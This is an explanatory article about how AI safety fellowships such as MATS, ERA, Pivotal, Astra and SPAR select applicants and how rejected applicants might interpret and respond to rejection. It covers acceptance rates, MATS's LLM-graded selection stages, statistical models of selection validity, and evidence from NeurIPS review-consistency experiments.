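# Handling rejection from AI safety fellowships such as MATS

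## How do these fellowships choose, and how many people do they turn away?

AI safety fellowships are research programmes that pair experienced mentors with newcomers to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Most are full-time and paid, and they typically last two to six months. They get far more applications than they have places, and the best-known ones turn away more than nine applicants in ten. Programme staff, mentors and former applicants tend to tell rejected applicants that selection is noisy, that a rejection does not show a lack of fit, and that they should apply again and do their own projects in the meantime. How far that advice holds depends a good deal on what the programmes assess and who does the assessing.

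### What the programmes offer

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) runs in Berkeley and London. The cohort starting on 19 January 2027 lasts twelve weeks, and fellows receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. They can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and more than 80% of those who apply get one. Each mentor or team runs a research project, called a stream, and chooses its own fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or slightly more than one fellow per mentor.

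ERA, in Cambridge, England, is smaller. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the Winter 2027 intake at 30 to 35 people. According to its *About the Fellowship*, the programme lasts ten weeks and pays £10,000, from which fellows cover their own housing. Pivotal, in London, used to take about 25 fellows at a time for nine weeks. It now advertises more than 15 funded weeks from 18 January. ERA starts on the same day and MATS a day later, so someone who applied to all three probably heard back from them at about the same time.

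Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra. Its *Astra Fellowship* page describes a five-month, in-person fellowship that pays $8,400 a month. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is part-time, remote and three months long, so people can do it alongside a job or a degree. It lists more than 130 projects for Spring 2026, and MATS recommends it as a way to gain research experience before applying there.

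People treat the full-time programmes as the way into the field largely because of where their alumni end up. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and Constellation says over 80% of Astra's first cohort are in full-time AI safety roles. Many mentors also work where fellows hope to get jobs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, one successful applicant describes wanting a faster route into AI safety than a master's degree, and dropping out of the degree programme when the offer came. These outcomes and connections explain why so many people apply, but they don't show how many alumni would have found such jobs anyway, since the programmes had already picked them from a large pool.

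### Acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, its first round with open applications. By Summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of everyone who submitted the first-stage form, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS now tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4–7%. The newest figure for a single round is 5.7%, for Summer 2026, from an analysis whose origins need explaining below. The acceptance rate fell steeply between 2022 and 2025, and there is no clear sign that it has fallen further since.

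In April 2026, Pivotal said that it accepted around 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accepted 1–5%. Pivotal's applicants fill in a main form and a section for each mentor they want. Shortlisted applicants then do a short video interview, a work task that the mentor sets, and a personal interview.

ERA does not give an overall acceptance rate. It invites roughly the top 20% of applicants to a first interview, then invites the ones it likes best to a shorter second interview and contacts their references. About four in five applicants are therefore rejected based on a form that takes about two hours to complete.

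There is no official acceptance rate for Astra either, and some of the information about its selection is hearsay. For example, a commenter on a forum notice of Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* asked whether anyone had heard back after the CodeSignal round. CodeSignal is a commercial coding test, so Astra probably uses one, but a stranger's comment is weak evidence.

SPAR is much easier to get into. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in the Fall 2025 round, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The number of applications per project ranged from five to 249.

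People who send more applications are clearly more likely to be accepted, but the increase is smaller than it would be if each application had an independent chance of success. In that case, a 13% success rate for people who sent one or two would imply about 50% for people who sent eight. Either mentors tend to agree about whom to reject, or people who apply widely are weaker candidates or write weaker applications.

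These programmes also differ in how much a rejection depends on a particular mentor. At SPAR the mentor decides, and at MATS the streams make the final choice. Pivotal finds that a strong match with a specific mentor can often matter more than overall background. ERA accepts people before finding them mentors, so an ERA rejection can't result directly from a mentor wanting someone with different skills, whereas a SPAR rejection easily can.

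### The MATS Summer 2026 round, stage by stage

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses of MATS admissions data, is the most detailed public account of how a fellowship rejects applicants. It is dated 10 May 2026, has no named author and is published on a separate website from MATS's own. MATS does not appear to have acknowledged it publicly.

It looks like internal work. It draws on anonymised application files and mentor evaluations from five cohorts, its recommendations concern the design of the Autumn 2026 round, and its total of 126 offers is consistent with the 120 places that MATS announced. But nobody seems to have edited it closely. A note about something "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI coding agent did much of the work, and the commentary sometimes contradicts the tables. The commentary in *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* says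 that the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's has grown, but the table on the same page shows it falling from 44% to 35%. The counts seem safer to use than the commentary.

The counts in this table come from *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | People remaining | Share of applicants | Lost at this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
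| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 212 |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% | 1,187 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 615 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 63 (waitlist) |

At the first stage, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more broad research areas, which MATS calls tracks. A large language model (LLM) then screened out the one in ten who clearly fell below a minimum bar.

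The second stage did most of the cutting. LLMs graded each applicant's materials against rubrics, and for the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined the grades into a composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution grade combined machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS also multiplied the research-skills grade by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on whether the applicant's experience was direct, adjacent or distant relative to the streams they had applied to. If two applicants had identical grades across the board, one whose research was in a distant field would get a composite 20% lower than one with directly relevant research. A good physicist could therefore fall below the cutoff even if no reviewer thought their physics was bad.

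Mentors became involved only at the third stage. Applicants applied to particular streams, and each stream reviewed its own applicants, often with interviews or a work test (a task similar to the fellowship's research or engineering). Many empirical streams also chose to use a research-taste test, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 393 people took it.

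Of the 804 people at this stage, 519 got some sign of interest from a stream, such as an invitation to an interview or a work test, and 285 got none. Of those 519, 330 were not ranked by any stream, and 63 were ranked but finished on the waitlist. Those 63 are the clearest near misses of the round, and they were very few compared with everyone who was rejected.

Of the 2,077 people who got no offer, 1,399 (67%) were rejected before any stream reviewed them. Most rejections were therefore based on an LLM's grading of the applicant's form and materials, not on a mentor's preference for someone else. It is unclear how far MATS staff checked those grades. The next section covers how well the grades track later performance.

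The 67% depends on the number of people at stream review, and the analysis gives three different counts. The general descriptions of the process have about 600 people advancing on the composite score, the funnel page has 804, and *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* has 1,059. The table uses 804 because it comes from the same tally as the counts for the stages before and after stream review.

The 600 probably refers to the planned cut. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* lists exceptions to that cut, including 14 people who advanced on their coding-test results and 118 "topped-ups" with lower composites. The 1,059 has no obvious explanation. If it were correct, the share of rejected applicants who never reached a stream would drop to 55%, still a majority.

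The odds varied somewhat by track. Of the people who chose the empirical track, 6.4% got an offer, compared with 5.4% for technical governance, 5.2% for theory, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some offers counted under one track came through another. The compute infrastructure figure is based on six people who got offers.

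Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 (37%) went to their first-choice stream, according to the matching page.

The applicant pool probably grew little, if at all, between Summer 2025 and Summer 2026. The applicant-pool page lists 1,454 completed applications for 2025 and 2,210 for 2026, but the increase is probably mostly due to a difference in counting. If about 7% of the people who completed every stage got into the Summer 2025 cohort, that is roughly 100 people. If those 100 were 4.3% of first-stage applicants, then about 2,300 people applied at the first stage that year.

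### How the process has changed since

MATS introduced central review in Summer 2026. For the Winter 2026 cohort, applicants submitted a short pre-application and then a separate application to each stream they wanted, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. Someone rejected by one mentor could still get a full reading from another. The central cut saved mentors a great deal of reading but removed that second chance for applicants with low scores.

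For Autumn 2026, MATS kept the central stages and had empirical applicants take standardised tests. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes two, each about an hour and a half long. One involved writing evaluations of LLM outputs, and the other tested research taste on a fictional scenario. Stream applications were due in the same week or so, and the applicant spent 20 to 25 hours on 14 answers for nine streams, out of 35 to 40 hours in total. Eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant, who also did badly on the first test, scoring 435 out of 600, but got in after a single 25-minute interview. This is one successful applicant's account, but it gives an idea of how much time someone rejected at a late stage may have spent applying.

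MATS's *Autumn 2026* page also bars applicants from using LLMs to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it. The rule is a little awkward given that the previous round used LLM grading.

The Winter 2027 round moved more of the testing ahead of the essays. MATS added a 20-minute reasoning test to the first form, covering numerical literacy, probability and spatial reasoning. Applicants to the empirical track who advanced then took one or two assessments of research taste and technical implementation, with three to five hours for the coding part. Only those who passed could choose streams. Applicants on the other tracks went straight from the form to stream selection. Mentors reviewed and ranked applicants in October and early November, and the final matching used both mentors' and applicants' rankings. Offers were due by mid-November.

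Because the tests now come first, empirical applicants who fail them no longer waste 20 hours writing essays. But a mentor who might have overlooked a poor test score, as one evidently did in the autumn, may never see their applications.

The wait between attempts has shortened too. MATS ran its first Autumn cohort in 2026 as part of a move to three fellowships a year. Application deadlines in 2026 fell on 18 January, 7 June and 6 September. MATS planned to finish its Summer decisions by early April, so someone turned away then had about two months before the June deadline, and the September deadline came thirteen weeks later. People who had applied earlier in the year could sign in to have the Winter 2027 form pre-filled with their previous answers.

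## How much does a rejection say about the applicant?

A rejection is informative about an applicant only if the scores and judgements behind it predict how good a researcher they would be. MATS appears to be the only programme with public data on this. Its mentors rate their fellows during the programme, and the unsigned analysis of its admissions data compares those ratings with the fellows' original applications.

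### Do applications predict how fellows perform?

Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well applications predicted the average of these four ratings in the three cohorts before Summer 2026. It uses education, technical background and a coding score, and for the two later cohorts it adds reviewers' scores for things like publications and research independence. These features explained 8% of the variance in ratings among 57 fellows in the first cohort, 34% among 67 in the second and 26% among 55 in the third.

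The page's commentary puts this at less than 25%, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts. But the higher figures are probably overestimates. With about seven features and 60 people, a regression will fit some of the noise, and the standard adjustment would cut the 34% to about 26% and the 26% to about 15%. On the other hand, the ratings are imprecise. According to MATS, a single "overall quality" factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation in them, probably because mentors who like a fellow rate that person highly on everything. Applications can't predict the arbitrary part of a rating, so they may predict real performance a bit better than these figures suggest.

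The coding test did worse. It predicted who got in but had no visible relation to how they did once there. All three cohorts took the same CodeSignal test, and MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* measures how well it predicted admission using the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUCs were 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Among the people admitted, the coding score's correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

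All of these results are seriously limited because only admitted fellows get ratings, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. If a programme takes only high scorers, its fellows' scores will differ little, and small differences predict little even when the test is good. This is called range restriction. Suppose a score correlates 0.5 with performance across all applicants, and a programme accepts the top 5% on that score alone. Among those accepted, the correlation would be only about 0.21, which is easy to mistake for zero in a cohort of 60.

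MATS also selects on several things. Someone who got in with a poor coding score presumably had something else to offer, such as a strong paper. That pushes the correlation among fellows down, possibly below zero, even if coding skill helps. So the CodeSignal finding is good evidence that the test doesn't help tell fellows apart, but much weaker evidence that a very low score is meaningless.

Inflating the MATS figures much to make up for this would be a mistake, because researchers have overdone such corrections before. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the corrections for range restriction in earlier hiring research in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. They concluded that selection methods are still useful but that their relationships with job performance are "considerably lower than previously thought".

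### Did mentors agree with the composite score?

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* predates any ratings of the Summer 2026 fellows, so it mostly evaluates that round's composite score by whether streams chose the people who scored well. For the empirical track, it reports an AUC of 0.82. This is partly circular, because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the streams, so most low scorers could not be ranked. Among the 791 people who did reach a stream, the AUC was 0.68, which is the fairer figure.

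The counts below are calculated from the percentages on the same page.

| Composite score | Applicants | Reached a stream | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, as a share of those who reached one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

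The lowest scorers rarely succeeded even when a stream did look at them. It is less clear whether there is a score below which nobody succeeds. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* asserts that there is and recommends an automatic cut-off, but its own table doesn't support this. Among the 575 people it covers, streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth, compared with 38% of the highest tenth. Pooling the tenths to reduce noise gives about 14% for the bottom 40% and 32% for the top 40%.

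MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at the 14 people with the lowest composite scores among those who advanced in the regular way, and no stream ranked any of them. However, their average composite was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, which may just mean that they advanced through another track and were never properly graded for the empirical one.

Agreement with mentors also doesn't prove that a score is accurate. The closest thing to an independent check is the five-hour take-home test for the stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly, which was designed without reference to MATS's rubrics. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a correlation of +0.05 between the composite and the test results of the 87 people who completed it, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.26. Since all 87 had already passed several cuts, range restriction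 is severe here too. The result rules out a strong relationship among people who get that far, but it is weak evidence about the whole applicant pool.

### A worked example

A simple model shows roughly how much a rejection should change someone's view of their own ability. Give each applicant a true ability Y and a selection score X, both normally distributed, with a correlation equal to the validity. The programme accepts everyone whose score is above a cut-off x, and an applicant counts as strong if their ability is above a cut-off y. Taylor and Russell proposed this model for hiring in 1939, and personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, the documentation for a statistics package, gives the formula for the people accepted:

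P(strong | accepted) = P(X ≥ x and Y ≥ y) / P(X ≥ x)

The formula for the people rejected follows from it:

P(strong | rejected) = [P(Y ≥ y) − P(X ≥ x and Y ≥ y)] / [1 − P(X ≥ x)]

Suppose the programme accepts 5% of applicants, "strong" means the top 5% of the pool, and the validity is 0.5. The 0.5 is a guess, but a reasonable one, since explaining 26% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.51.

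Out of 10,000 applicants, 500 are strong and 500 are accepted, but only 122 are both. A strong applicant therefore has about a 24% chance of acceptance. The other 378 strong applicants are among the 9,500 rejected, so a rejection lowers the chance that an applicant is strong from 5% to 4.0%. An acceptance raises it to 24%.

| Validity | Chance that a strong applicant is accepted | Chance of being strong after acceptance | Chance of being strong after rejection |
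| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 0.15 | 9% | 9% | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 24% | 4.0% |
| 0.7 | 39% | 39% | 3.2% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 64% | 1.9% |

The second and third columns match because the programme accepts exactly as many people as there are strong applicants. O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables*, a reprint of the 1939 figures, lists the same 9% for a validity of 0.15.

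A rejection is weak evidence about an applicant, mainly because nearly everyone is rejected. Even if the selection process had a validity of 0.7, which would be very good, a rejection would lower the chance that an applicant is strong only from 5% to 3.2%. At a validity of 0.5, rejected applicants would average 0.05 standard deviations below the whole pool, and each would have a 48% chance of being in its better half.

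In the model, the programme rejects 76% of strong applicants, meaning those in the top 5%. Even so, 96% of the people it rejects are outside the top 5%, so a rejected applicant can't conclude that they are probably a strong one. Because selection is noisy, they have reason to stay close to what they believed about their ability before applying, but the rejection is no reason to raise that estimate.

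The 4% is also an average over everyone rejected, and the chance depends heavily on the stage. In Summer 2026, 36.5% of MATS applicants reached stream review. If a single score with a validity of 0.5 had decided every stage, someone cut before stream review would have a 1.7% chance of being in the top 5%. Someone rejected at stream review would have an 8.5% chance, which is higher than the 5% they started with. The chance would be about 14% for people who just missed the cut-off (the next 5% of scores) and 0.2% for those with the lowest tenth of scores. A rejection at the first screen is therefore fairly strong evidence against being near the top of the pool, while a place on the waitlist makes being near the top more likely.

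In real selection, the stages probably contrast less than this, because the early ones rely on thinner evidence. One writer of career advice told applicants that a rejection without an interview means they clearly aren't ready. A MATS mentor disagreed, having found CV screening very noisy and too favourable to people with recognisable credentials. The mentor sets applicants a ten-hour work task, learns far more from it than from a CV, and accepts many people whose CVs look mediocre. The writer then changed the advice to say that such applicants might not be ready.

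### Reasons other than chance

Good applicants also get rejected for reasons other than random error. SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong applicants than places, look for very specific skills, and each decide differently. The mentors also change between rounds, so a new application gets a fresh review. SPAR has an interest in encouraging people to reapply, but it acknowledges that some rejections mean the applicant should build more skills first.

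The MATS data support much of SPAR's account. The waitlist shows that there were too few places. Streams also looked for different things, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. Those working on interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills. Streams on control and oversight, which develop ways to supervise AI systems that may be untrustworthy, favoured software engineering and soft skills. In streams that evaluate what models can do, applicants with better soft-skills grades were less likely to be ranked.

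A composite with fixed weights can't suit every stream. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares how 25 streams ranked applicants with how the composite ranked them. The correlations range from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of 0.20. Most streams ranked only five to 13 people, so the individual correlations mean little. In a stream that ranked eight people, −0.60 could easily be chance. But the low median suggests that once mentors had a shortlist they liked, the composite had little to do with whom they put first.

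Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, runs his own selection process alongside MATS's. Central review turned down 14 of his trainees, but at least one stream ranked eight of them anyway. Of the nine who passed, streams ranked five, about the same proportion. Some of this may be Nanda ranking people he had already picked. Even so, an experienced mentor wanted people whom the composite would have excluded.

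Luck should even out over several applications, but someone who lacks the skill a mentor needs will probably get the same answer from that mentor next time. However, a rejection for a poor match is even weaker evidence of the applicant's general ability than a noisy score is.

### Different verdicts on the same person

The MATS applicant who got in despite rejections from eight of nine streams had already been rejected by Astra and by OpenAI's safety fellowship. OpenAI's safety team ran the one stream that accepted them.

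Another applicant had the opposite experience, getting into Astra but not MATS. They had got full marks on MATS's coding test, and a mentor they hadn't applied to had invited them to do a work test. MARS, a mostly online programme for students that starts with two weeks in Cambridge, also rejected them, but ERA accepted them. Astra and MATS share coding scores and references, so the two programmes reached different conclusions from partly the same evidence.

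Occasionally a rejection is a mistake. SPAR emailed the same applicant to say that every project had rejected them. Then two mentors who had interviewed them got in touch, surprised that the applicant hadn't got in. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and the applicant got a place after all.

Such accounts come mostly from people who eventually succeeded somewhere. People who get rejected everywhere have less reason to write about it, so we can't use these accounts to estimate how often a rejection is followed by an acceptance elsewhere. The MATS data are better because they include everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint stream rejected 80 people after they completed its five-hour test, and other streams ranked 29% of them, or about 23 people.

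The model also predicts mixed results. If two programmes each accept 5% of applicants, with a validity of 0.5 and independent errors, someone accepted by one has only about a 12% chance of being accepted by the other. In practice, programmes see similar CVs and often the same references, so they probably agree more often than that.

### The NeurIPS experiments

No fellowship seems to have had two separate groups judge the same applicants. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has done this twice with papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as programme chairs in 2014. Two committees independently reviewed 166 papers and disagreed on 43 of them (26%). Committees deciding at random would have disagreed on 36%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

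The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got very similar results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of papers. The second committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the first had accepted, but accepted only 14.9% of those the first had rejected. Rejections were much more repeatable than acceptances, as one would expect when most papers get rejected.

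More recent work supports this. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, with no robust trend between 2017 and 2025. Individual reviewers agree even less. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that independent reviewers comparing pairs of papers agreed 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

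Fellowships are much more selective than NeurIPS, which accepted about 23% of papers in 2014, so their choices are probably less repeatable. In the 2021 data, at an acceptance rate of 3.1%, 88.8% of each committee's picks were not picked by the other. Each committee picked only about 27 papers at that rate, so the exact figure is unreliable. But if fellowship selection is similarly noisy, different judges would choose a mostly different cohort.

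Fellowship selection differs from NeurIPS reviewing in ways that limit the comparison. NeurIPS reviewers are supposed to apply a common standard to a finished paper, whereas a mentor is choosing someone for a particular project, so two mentors can choose differently without either being wrong. Some fellowships also use interviews and work tests, which provide information that a paper reviewer doesn't have.

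Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example if both judged papers by counting their references. They found that about half of the variance in reviewers' scores, after allowing for harsh and lenient reviewers, was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. They also compared the scores with later citations. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among rejected ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Part of the difference may arise because the accepted papers all had high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower the correlation. Still, one rejected paper went on to collect more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

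The comparison fits least well for the part of the process where MATS rejected most people, because LLMs did the grading there. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing and revising papers with LLMs, reports that LLM review committees were considerably more consistent than human ones. So if an LLM grader undervalues an applicant, they may get much the same grade when they submit the same material again, as long as the model and rubric haven't changed.

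## What should one do in the months after a rejection?

If an unchanged application is likely to get a similar grade, a rejected applicant needs to work out what to change. The letters they receive rarely help much with this. In 2026, someone who had received several rejection letters collected examples from more than 20 organisations in and around AI safety and compared them with the help of an LLM. Almost all the organisations told people to apply again. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory AI safety courses, although many applicants to competitive fellowships have presumably taken those already.

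The collector thinks rejected applicants fall into four types. Near misses would have been a good fit, but the programme ran out of places. Others need more training or knowledge of the field first. Some applied to the wrong stream, for example a technical one when their strengths are in governance. The rest are long shots, who might not be a good fit even with more training.

"Apply again" is good advice for someone who was nearly accepted. Someone who needs training should get it first, and someone who applied to the wrong stream should apply for something else. For someone with little chance of getting in, each new round mostly uses up time.

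These types are one person's way of sorting applicants and don't come from admissions data, so nobody knows how many applicants belong to each. They also leave out people whose problem is a visa, their location or money, as the collector acknowledges. But the right next step differs so much between the types that even a rough guess is useful.

### Working out what went wrong

The stage at which a programme rejected someone is the best evidence most applicants have of the reason. At MATS in Summer 2026, most people who reached stream review had grades good enough for a mentor to look at them, so the likely problems were fit, the interview or the number of places. Someone cut earlier should look at their experience and how they described it. Rejection at the same stage can mean something different elsewhere. ERA interviews so few people that an applicant can be well above average and still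 not get an interview.

The rejection letter can also be a clue to how strong an application was, if the organisation sends more than one version. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, has seven. SPAR has a separate letter for applicants in its top 10%, and Lateral Workshop, a short programme for experienced professionals, writes separately to its strongest rejected applicants. General praise is a much weaker clue. The collector wrote two template letters for programmes to copy, and even the one for people who need a lot more training says there were many more strong applicants than places.

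Detailed feedback is rare and mostly goes to applicants who reached the later stages. One person who reached the third stage at MATS received long comments on their work test, although an LLM had generated much of the text. Some organisations give no feedback because they lack the time or worry about legal claims, so an applicant shouldn't read anything into silence.

A friend can give some of the missing feedback. When an undergraduate asked for help in *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, one person replied that the student would get better answers by saying what they had applied for and what stage they had reached, and by sharing their CV if they had failed at screening. A friend needs the same information, plus the application itself. Reviewers sometimes have only a few minutes for a first-stage application, so the friend should read it that quickly and then try to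 say what the applicant can do and which problem they want to work on. If the friend can't, a reviewer probably couldn't either. A friend who works in the field can also judge whether the answers are good.

One person who got into MATS after several other fellowships rejected them thinks programmes should do more for applicants who narrowly miss out. Programmes had written in rejection emails that they were impressed by this person's profile, which came across as a bit hollow. The applicant proposed that programmes instead write letters of recommendation when they are comfortable doing so. Each letter would name the applicant's specific strengths and weaknesses, explain why the programme didn't make an offer, and suggest that other fellowships fast-track them. Another programme could then check these claims against its own work test.

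This seems like a good idea, but such letters take much longer to write than a standard email and only help if other fellowships take them seriously. The applicant suspects that only big programmes like MATS and Astra could start the practice. The collector of rejection letters had a similar idea but doubted that programmes would trust each other enough. No programme appears to offer these letters yet. For now, someone who was narrowly rejected can ask a mentor who interviewed them what their main weakness was, and whether the mentor would give them a reference.

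### Faults that take days or weeks to fix

Lateral Workshop received over 700 applications for its first three-day programme. Jacob, who reviewed them, found that most unsuccessful applicants hadn't absorbed the AI safety field's priorities. The workshop interviewed nearly everyone who could explain those priorities clearly. Many applicants wrote about real risks that were better suited to neighbouring fields or that companies and governments were already working on. This is one reviewer's impression of applicants to a programme for experienced professionals, so it may not hold for research fellowships.

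MATS data suggest that another introductory course is unlikely to help much unless it changes what the applicant understands. Applicants ranked a list of AI risks, and MATS scored how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that at least one stream ranked 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth of applicants, compared with 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth. Much of the gap arose because low scorers tended not to reach the streams at all. Involvement in more kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, predicted almost nothing, with an AUC of 0.53.

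Learning the field's priorities takes weeks rather than months. One careers adviser who has spoken with hundreds of people about AI safety careers recommends a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, which takes about seven weeks at half an hour a day. The adviser's test is whether you could talk to someone at an AI safety conference for 30 minutes and leave them thinking you understood the core problems and a few potential solutions.

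Memorising the approved answers is a bad shortcut. Jacob disliked answers that seemed to guess at what the workshop wanted to hear. MATS's score, though, rewards agreement with a reference order. Applicants who disagree with the usual priorities should probably show that they know them, then explain why they disagree.

Other faults take a day or two to fix. Jacob mentions badly formatted CVs, vague language, and answers about strengths that repeat the CV. Some applicants also left out good evidence of commitment, such as organising a Saturday reading group or taking time off work to study.

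Applications written by LLMs consistently did worse at Lateral Workshop, which discouraged LLM use but didn't ban it. Jacob thinks an LLM slightly improves a poor application but leaves it far below the bar, while a good application sounds more like everyone else's and may lose its best ideas. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports a similar pattern. MATS ran applicants' explanations of their risk rankings through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Streams ranked 9.7% of the 1,546 people whose text Pangram classed as human, and 5.1% of the 430 whose text it classed as AI-generated.

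Rewriting an application by hand wouldn't necessarily double someone's chances. Weaker applicants may use LLMs more, and the detector makes mistakes, especially with non-native English speakers who use an LLM for editing. But rewriting takes only a few hours, and MATS now bans LLM-written applications anyway.

### Building a record

Skill gaps take months to close. Besides SPAR, MATS recommends gaining research experience through a master's or PhD with a strong supervisor, or through independent projects. For technical skills, it suggests bootcamps such as ARENA and ML4Good, plus coding challenges for applicants to streams that use a coding screen. It also tells applicants to publish their work, partly because that helps them find referees.

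Nobody can do all of this in the evenings, so what comes first should depend on the diagnosis. Someone who can't yet run an experiment needs something like ARENA before a research project. One rejected applicant got a letter suggesting they fill their sparse GitHub page with AI safety projects, but they couldn't do that until they had learned the engineering the programme was supposed to teach. Someone who can already run experiments can start a small project of their own without having to get in anywhere first.

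One applicant, rejected by almost every AI safety programme, found a project in a SPAR work test. The test involved logit difference amplification, a method that compares two versions of a model, such as before and after extra training, and exaggerates the differences between their next-word predictions. This makes rare side effects of the training easier to find. The mentor suggested trying the method on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The mentor then rejected the applicant, who pursued the idea anyway and got a paper into a NeurIPS workshop. A paper they read for another application led to a second workshop paper, on memory failures in AI agents. They were still trying to get into a programme when they described this, so publishing doesn't guarantee a place.

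A beginner could plan a similar project for six weeks at about eight hours a week. It could test whether amplification reveals one particular unwanted behaviour in a model's reasoning more often than ordinary sampling does. One small open-weight model, one retrained version of it and three or four strengths of amplification would be enough. They should spend the first two weeks replicating a published result, because a known answer lets them check that their code works, and the next two running the new comparison. In the fifth week, they read a sample of the outputs by hand and look for mundane explanations of the result, and in the sixth they write it up.

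The output would be public code and a post of perhaps 2,000 words that also covers what didn't work. If the replication still fails after two weeks, it's better to narrow the question than to extend the schedule. Anyone who builds on a work test should ask the programme before publishing details of the test, since later applicants may get the same one.

AI agents can now do much of the coding for a project like this, so the code alone is weaker evidence of the applicant's ability than it once was. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that automation was raising the standard for human contributions. The choice of question and the checks on the result are probably better evidence, and the applicant should be able to defend both in an interview.

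### What do selectors reward?

In Summer 2026, MATS applicants could name up to two referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 people with a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. The comparison is a little unfair, because MATS collected references at the second stage, and many of the people it had already screened out had none. Excluding people without a reference raises the 7.2% to about 8.9%, still less than half of 19.6%.

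The referee may not have caused the difference, though. People often get such a referee by doing AI safety research with them, and the research would help on its own. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows in the previous cohort who had a referee from an AI safety organisation got slightly higher ratings from their mentors, averaging 7.65 compared with 7.31. But among the 59 fellows with complete data, referee type did not improve predictions of these ratings once the model included reviewers' scores. A positive reference from a famous researcher who barely knows the applicant would probably help much less than the 19.6% suggests.

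The evidence for doing relevant research is somewhat better. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* uses data on 480 empirical applicants who had reached the streams to estimate which grades best predicted whether a stream would rank someone. Research skill, adjusted for relevance, got 57% of the weight, mathematics 23%, software engineering 15% and machine-learning engineering none.

Streams ranked only 65 of these people, and the engineering grades overlap, so the zero isn't reliable. People also need some machine-learning engineering to do the research. But someone who already has the basics would probably gain more from a project close to a mentor's work than from another engineering course.

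The evidence on publications is weaker than it looks. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that a score for applicants' publication records was the strongest single predictor of whether fellows in two recent cohorts went on to publish. This suggests that people who have published tend to publish again. But the cohorts were small (21 and 87 fellows), and everyone in them had already been accepted, so the result doesn't show that adding a paper gets anyone selected. There are also exceptions, such as *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, which was written by someone with no machine-learning experience on their resume.

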